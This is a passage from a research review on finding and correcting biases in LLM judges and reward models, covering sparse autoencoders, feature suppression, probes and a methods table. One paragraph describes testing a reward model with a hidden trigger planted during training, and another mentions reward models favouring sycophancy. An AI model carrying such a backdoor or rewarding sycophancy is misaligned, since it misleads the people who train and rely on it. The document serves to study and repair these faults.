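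The citations also followed the estimated scores only loosely. On new comparisons, the model predicted citations with only 3–23% less squared error than a baseline that assumed each quality was always cited at its usual rate. Difference features avoid misleading explanations because an SAE audit uses the judge's verdicts and ignores its stated reasons.

### SAEs inside reward models

With open weights, researchers can apply SAEs to the evaluator's own internal states and change those states while it runs. Most published work on this concerns reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce a preference for Markdown formatting, such as bold text and headings, in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

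They used SAEs that others had already trained on the original Llama model. They generated 500 answers, each with and without Markdown, and recorded how each feature's activation differed between the two versions. They picked the ten features with the largest and most consistent increases under Markdown. While the reward model scored an answer, they set these features to zero and replaced the model's internal state with the SAE's reconstruction.

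RM-Bench, their test, varies which answer has the better formatting. These are average accuracies for the six models:

| Better formatting | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| Neither | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Wrong answer | 46.2 | 53.5 |

The fall in the first row is expected, because formatting had been helping the models for the wrong reason. The gap between the first and last rows shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Either the ten features account for only part of the preference for formatting, or the answers differ in other aspects of style that the models reward.

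The features' automatic descriptions need checking. One feature's description was about sections that highlight key attributes of items or concepts, but its strongest examples all contained the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. Someone who saw only the description could have read a preference for asterisks as a preference about content.

Sun and colleagues call sparse features a prerequisite for this kind of correction. When they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain answers from the internal states, accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But this method subtracts the same amount from every answer, even those without formatting. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a more selective method without an SAE. They found the direction that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and removed only as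 much of it as each answer's final internal state contained. This reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and position in five reward models, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. An SAE is therefore useful for such corrections but not always necessary.

Fein and colleagues report that two other biases resisted this treatment: sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) and a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. Difference features may have similar trouble, since each feature is also a single direction. Sycophancy would be especially hard to find in embeddings of the answers alone, because recognising it requires knowing what the user believes.

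*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies changes that reverse a reward model's verdict but should not affect it. The researchers reworded answers without changing their meaning, added stock phrases that praised or warned about an answer, and tested a reward model with a hidden trigger planted during training. They trained SAEs on the internal states of four reward models, then trained classifiers to recognise pairs whose verdict had flipped. For reworded answers about harmlessness, the classifiers were 92–95% accurate with SAE features but only 51–56% with the original internal states.

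They tried two repairs. One suppresses the features whose activations rose most after the changes. The other leaves the internal states alone and learns a correction to the score from all the SAE features. These are the results for one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B:

| Repair | Change to the answers | Flipped verdicts restored (%) | Original verdicts kept (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
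| None | – | 0 | 100 | 83.0 |
| Suppression | Rewording | 44.0 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Suppression | Stock phrases | 60.5 | 74.8 | 57.9 |
| Learned correction | Rewording | 33.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| Learned correction | Stock phrases | 95.2 | 93.9 | 82.6 |

Suppression lowered this model's score on a general benchmark by more than 20 points, so the unstable features evidently also carried useful information. The other three models lost at most about 7 points. For the hidden trigger, suppression restored 95.1% of verdicts on the harmlessness data, compared with 21.3% for the learned correction.

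Neither SteerRM nor the instability study produces a list of unsuspected preferences. Sun and colleagues had to name formatting before they could build the pairs, and the instability study finds features that respond to changes its researchers chose. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) supervises its features, so it relies even more on choices made in advance. During training, it assigns one feature to each attribute on a fixed list, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and uses rewritten answers to train the feature to represent that attribute. It can then rank these attributes by their influence on scores in a new dataset, without data on which answers people preferred. The supervision removes most of the doubt about what a feature stands for, but an attribute that isn't on the list won't get a feature.

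### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge may give a wrong verdict even though its internal states contain enough information for a better one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested this with a probe, a small classifier that they trained to predict human preferences from a judge's activations. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. These are average agreements with the human labels for 50 open-weight judges, where guessing would score 0.5:

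| Source of the choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The gap between 0.456 and 0.846 overstates how much better the judges could have done. The probe was trained on human labels from the same benchmark, which the judges were not given. It could also have learned that shorter answers usually win there, a rule that scores 0.799 alone. The fourth row is more informative because Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The remaining 0.686 is well above chance, so the activations contain information about quality beyond these features, although other surface features could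 still contribute.

Across eight benchmarks, the probe helped most where length alone predicted the human label. On HH-RLHF, where length did not predict the label, the probe scored 0.563, while the verdicts averaged over both answer orders scored 0.582. The probe also gave no advantage on two benchmarks where judges score one answer at a time.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

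- Information can be decoded if a probe can predict something, such as the better answer, from the judge's activations.
- An internal state influences the verdict if changing it while the judge runs changes the verdict.
- The judge used the information if it relied on it when forming its own verdict.

A probe may be able to tell from a judge's activations which of two answers is warmer even if warmth doesn't affect the judge's verdict. The judge may represent warmth simply because it read the words. If adding more of the warmth direction to the activations changes the verdict, then warmth can influence the judge. But the change may have pushed the activations to values that never occur with real answers. To show that the judge normally uses warmth, researchers would need evidence that its ordinary verdicts depend on it.

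The evidence for influence comes from 41 judges. Replacing a judge's internal state with one from another input could flip its verdict starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict could be read from the activations only at about 91%. Mukherjee and Sitaram also reduced position bias by 33–54% by switching off the attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in it. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a direction associated with length eliminated length bias but didn't improve agreement with people.

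They don't settle whether the third claim holds for the information about quality that their probe decodes. A judge that scores below chance on LLMBar evidently doesn't use that information well there. How early a judge's verdict could be changed was almost uncorrelated with how much its probe gained (0.06), so evidence for one claim can't be used as evidence for another.

### Describing the answers or the judge

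The text embeddings in an SAE audit come from a different model than the judge, so difference features describe the answers and not the judge's reasoning. If warm answers win more often, the audit can't show whether the judge represents warmth at all. Features from a separate reader model have the same limitation. Only the judge's own activations can show what it represents, and even decoding a concept from them doesn't show that the judge used it.

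The separation also makes the embedding method widely usable. The three judges that Wedgwood and colleagues audited are closed models, so outside researchers can collect their verdicts but can't inspect their activations. One set of features was also enough for all three judges. Internal features are harder to share between models. Sun and colleagues took the formatting features they had chosen for one reward model and suppressed them in another with the same base model. The second model's average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%, whereas suppressing features chosen for that model had raised it to 68.1%.

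A judge's internal activations are better for finding preferences that depend on the question or on whether an answer is correct, because the judge processes the question together with the answers.

An auditor could also combine the methods. Difference features could find candidate preferences in a closed judge's verdicts, a language model could propose more, and BiasScope's rewriting step could test them all, with a neutral rewrite for comparison. Nobody appears to have run the main methods on the same judge, so it isn't known how much their lists overlap.

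| Method | Access needed | Kind of bias found | Validation | Known blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on text embeddings | Answers and verdicts | Common, describable differences associated with winning | Tests of the descriptions and of the association with verdicts | Correctness, rare differences and preferences that depend on the question; doesn't establish cause |
| BiasScope | Queries to the judge, and pairs with known correct answers | Qualities that lead the judge to accept wrong answers | Higher error rate after rewriting | Questions without a correct answer; biases the teacher doesn't propose; effects of length |
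| Inverse Constitutional AI | Answers and verdicts | Principles that a language model can state after reading pairs | How well the principles reproduce the choices | Differences the language model doesn't notice; doesn't establish cause |
| Choice model of stated reasons | Queries to the judge, with explanations | Qualities the judge cites | Predictions for new comparisons, and agreement with human grades | Influences the judge doesn't cite; length, topic and opinion in the essay audit |
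| SAE inside a reward model | Weights and a suitable SAE | Biases named in advance, or features that respond to chosen changes | Accuracy after suppressing or correcting features | Unsuspected biases; closed models |
| Probes and interventions | Weights and labelled pairs | Known surface biases, and information missing from the verdict | Controls for surface features, and changes to activations | New preferences without a name; whether the judge used the information; closed models |
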